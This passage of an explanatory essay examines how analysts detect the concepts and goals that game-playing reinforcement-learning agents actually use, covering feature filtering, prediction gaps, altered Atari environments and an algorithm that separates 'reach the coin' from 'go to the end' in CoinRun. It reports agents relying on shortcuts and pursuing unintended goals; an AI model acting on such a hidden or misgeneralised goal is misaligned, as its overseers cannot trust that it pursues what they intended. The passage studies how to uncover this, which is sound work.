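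The search still needed a lot of filtering. About 65,000 features form roughly two billion pairs, and many of the top candidates were artefacts, such as pairs in which one word activated both features. Nick and Lily also discarded very rare and very common features, whose scores can be misleading. This could remove a rare but decisive concept that an analyst needs, or a common one like "there is open space to the right", which holds nearly all the time in CoinRun.

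An analyst who learns features without labels still has to choose among them. Keeping the features linked with reward brings the intended goal back into the analysis. To explain behaviour, it is better to keep the features linked with the model's actions. In the corridor, "coin" and "open space" would still be equally linked with those actions, but reporting both at least lets readers see the ambiguity.

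### Is the leftover behaviour predictable?

An analyst can look for signs of a missing concept, without knowing what it is, by comparing two sets of predictions of the agent's moves on held-out episodes, one based on the listed concepts and the other on everything on the screen. If the first set is correct for 80% of moves and the second for 95%, something outside the list accounts for at least part of the difference. Peng and colleagues discuss a similar "prediction-explanation gap" in science, where models that use all the available data often predict better than models limited to variables people have specified.

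A list of concepts can predict nearly all of an agent's moves and still omit the cue the agent uses. Suppose a Pong agent always moves towards the height of the opponent's paddle, but the list mentions only the ball. If following the ball and following the opponent lead to different moves in just 3% of frames, predictions from the list are right 97% of the time and predictions from the whole screen 100%. Many people would ignore that gap, yet predictions from the list are wrong in every frame where the two cues disagree. The analyst should therefore examine what the errors have in common as well as count them.

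In the corridor, the gap is exactly zero, so the test does not detect the missing concept. It can do so only if that concept sometimes diverges from the listed ones in the recorded episodes.

A gap can also appear because the listed concepts are too coarse. "The ball is above the paddle" doesn't record how far above, so if an agent responds to the exact distance, the concepts will leave some of its behaviour unexplained even if they mention the right objects. Adding finer thresholds would close that sort of gap, but not one caused by a missing object. The comparison can also miss a gap, because a weak predictor may fail to find a pattern that is on the screen.

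### Changing the environment

When two concepts always occur together in the recordings, the analyst has to create situations in which they don't. Blüml and colleagues did this for many Atari games, mostly by making them easier, for example by stopping the cars on a road the player has to cross. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and an altered version. Their average scores rose clearly in 13 games and fell in two. The network agents' scores fell in most of the games, and even the most robust type, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in ten. Agents based on decision trees and objects did better, losing less than 30% in nine games.

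Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts. A lower score is good evidence that an agent hasn't learned to play as people do, but it doesn't identify the concept the agent used instead, and it may not indicate a shortcut at all. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the dangers from Kangaroo in the *HackAtari* experiments, the score of agents trained on the original game fell from 1,838 points to zero. But agents trained on the altered game also scored zero, possibly because they rarely came across any reward without enemies to punch. The Pong result is much more informative because retrained agents mastered the altered version and the decision tree had already suggested which concept to test.

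A change to the environment also distinguishes only between goals that would lead to different behavior after the change. Placing the coin at random distinguished "reach the coin" from "go to the end", but it took a permeable wall to distinguish "go to the wall" from "move right". Blüml and colleagues had more than 224 variations of over 33 games, but they warn that developers may eventually fit their agents to these variations, which would make the tests less revealing.

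Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate the search for alternatives. Their algorithm, owned by Aligned AI, compared the original CoinRun levels with recordings from 50 altered levels that contained no reward information. It produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between the functions by picking one of two images. After further training with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued both goals without asking a person to choose collected it in 65.4%.

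This is a promising way to alert someone to an omitted goal, but the evidence comes from one game, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm also had recordings from levels where the coin was no longer always at the end, so someone had already thought of moving it.
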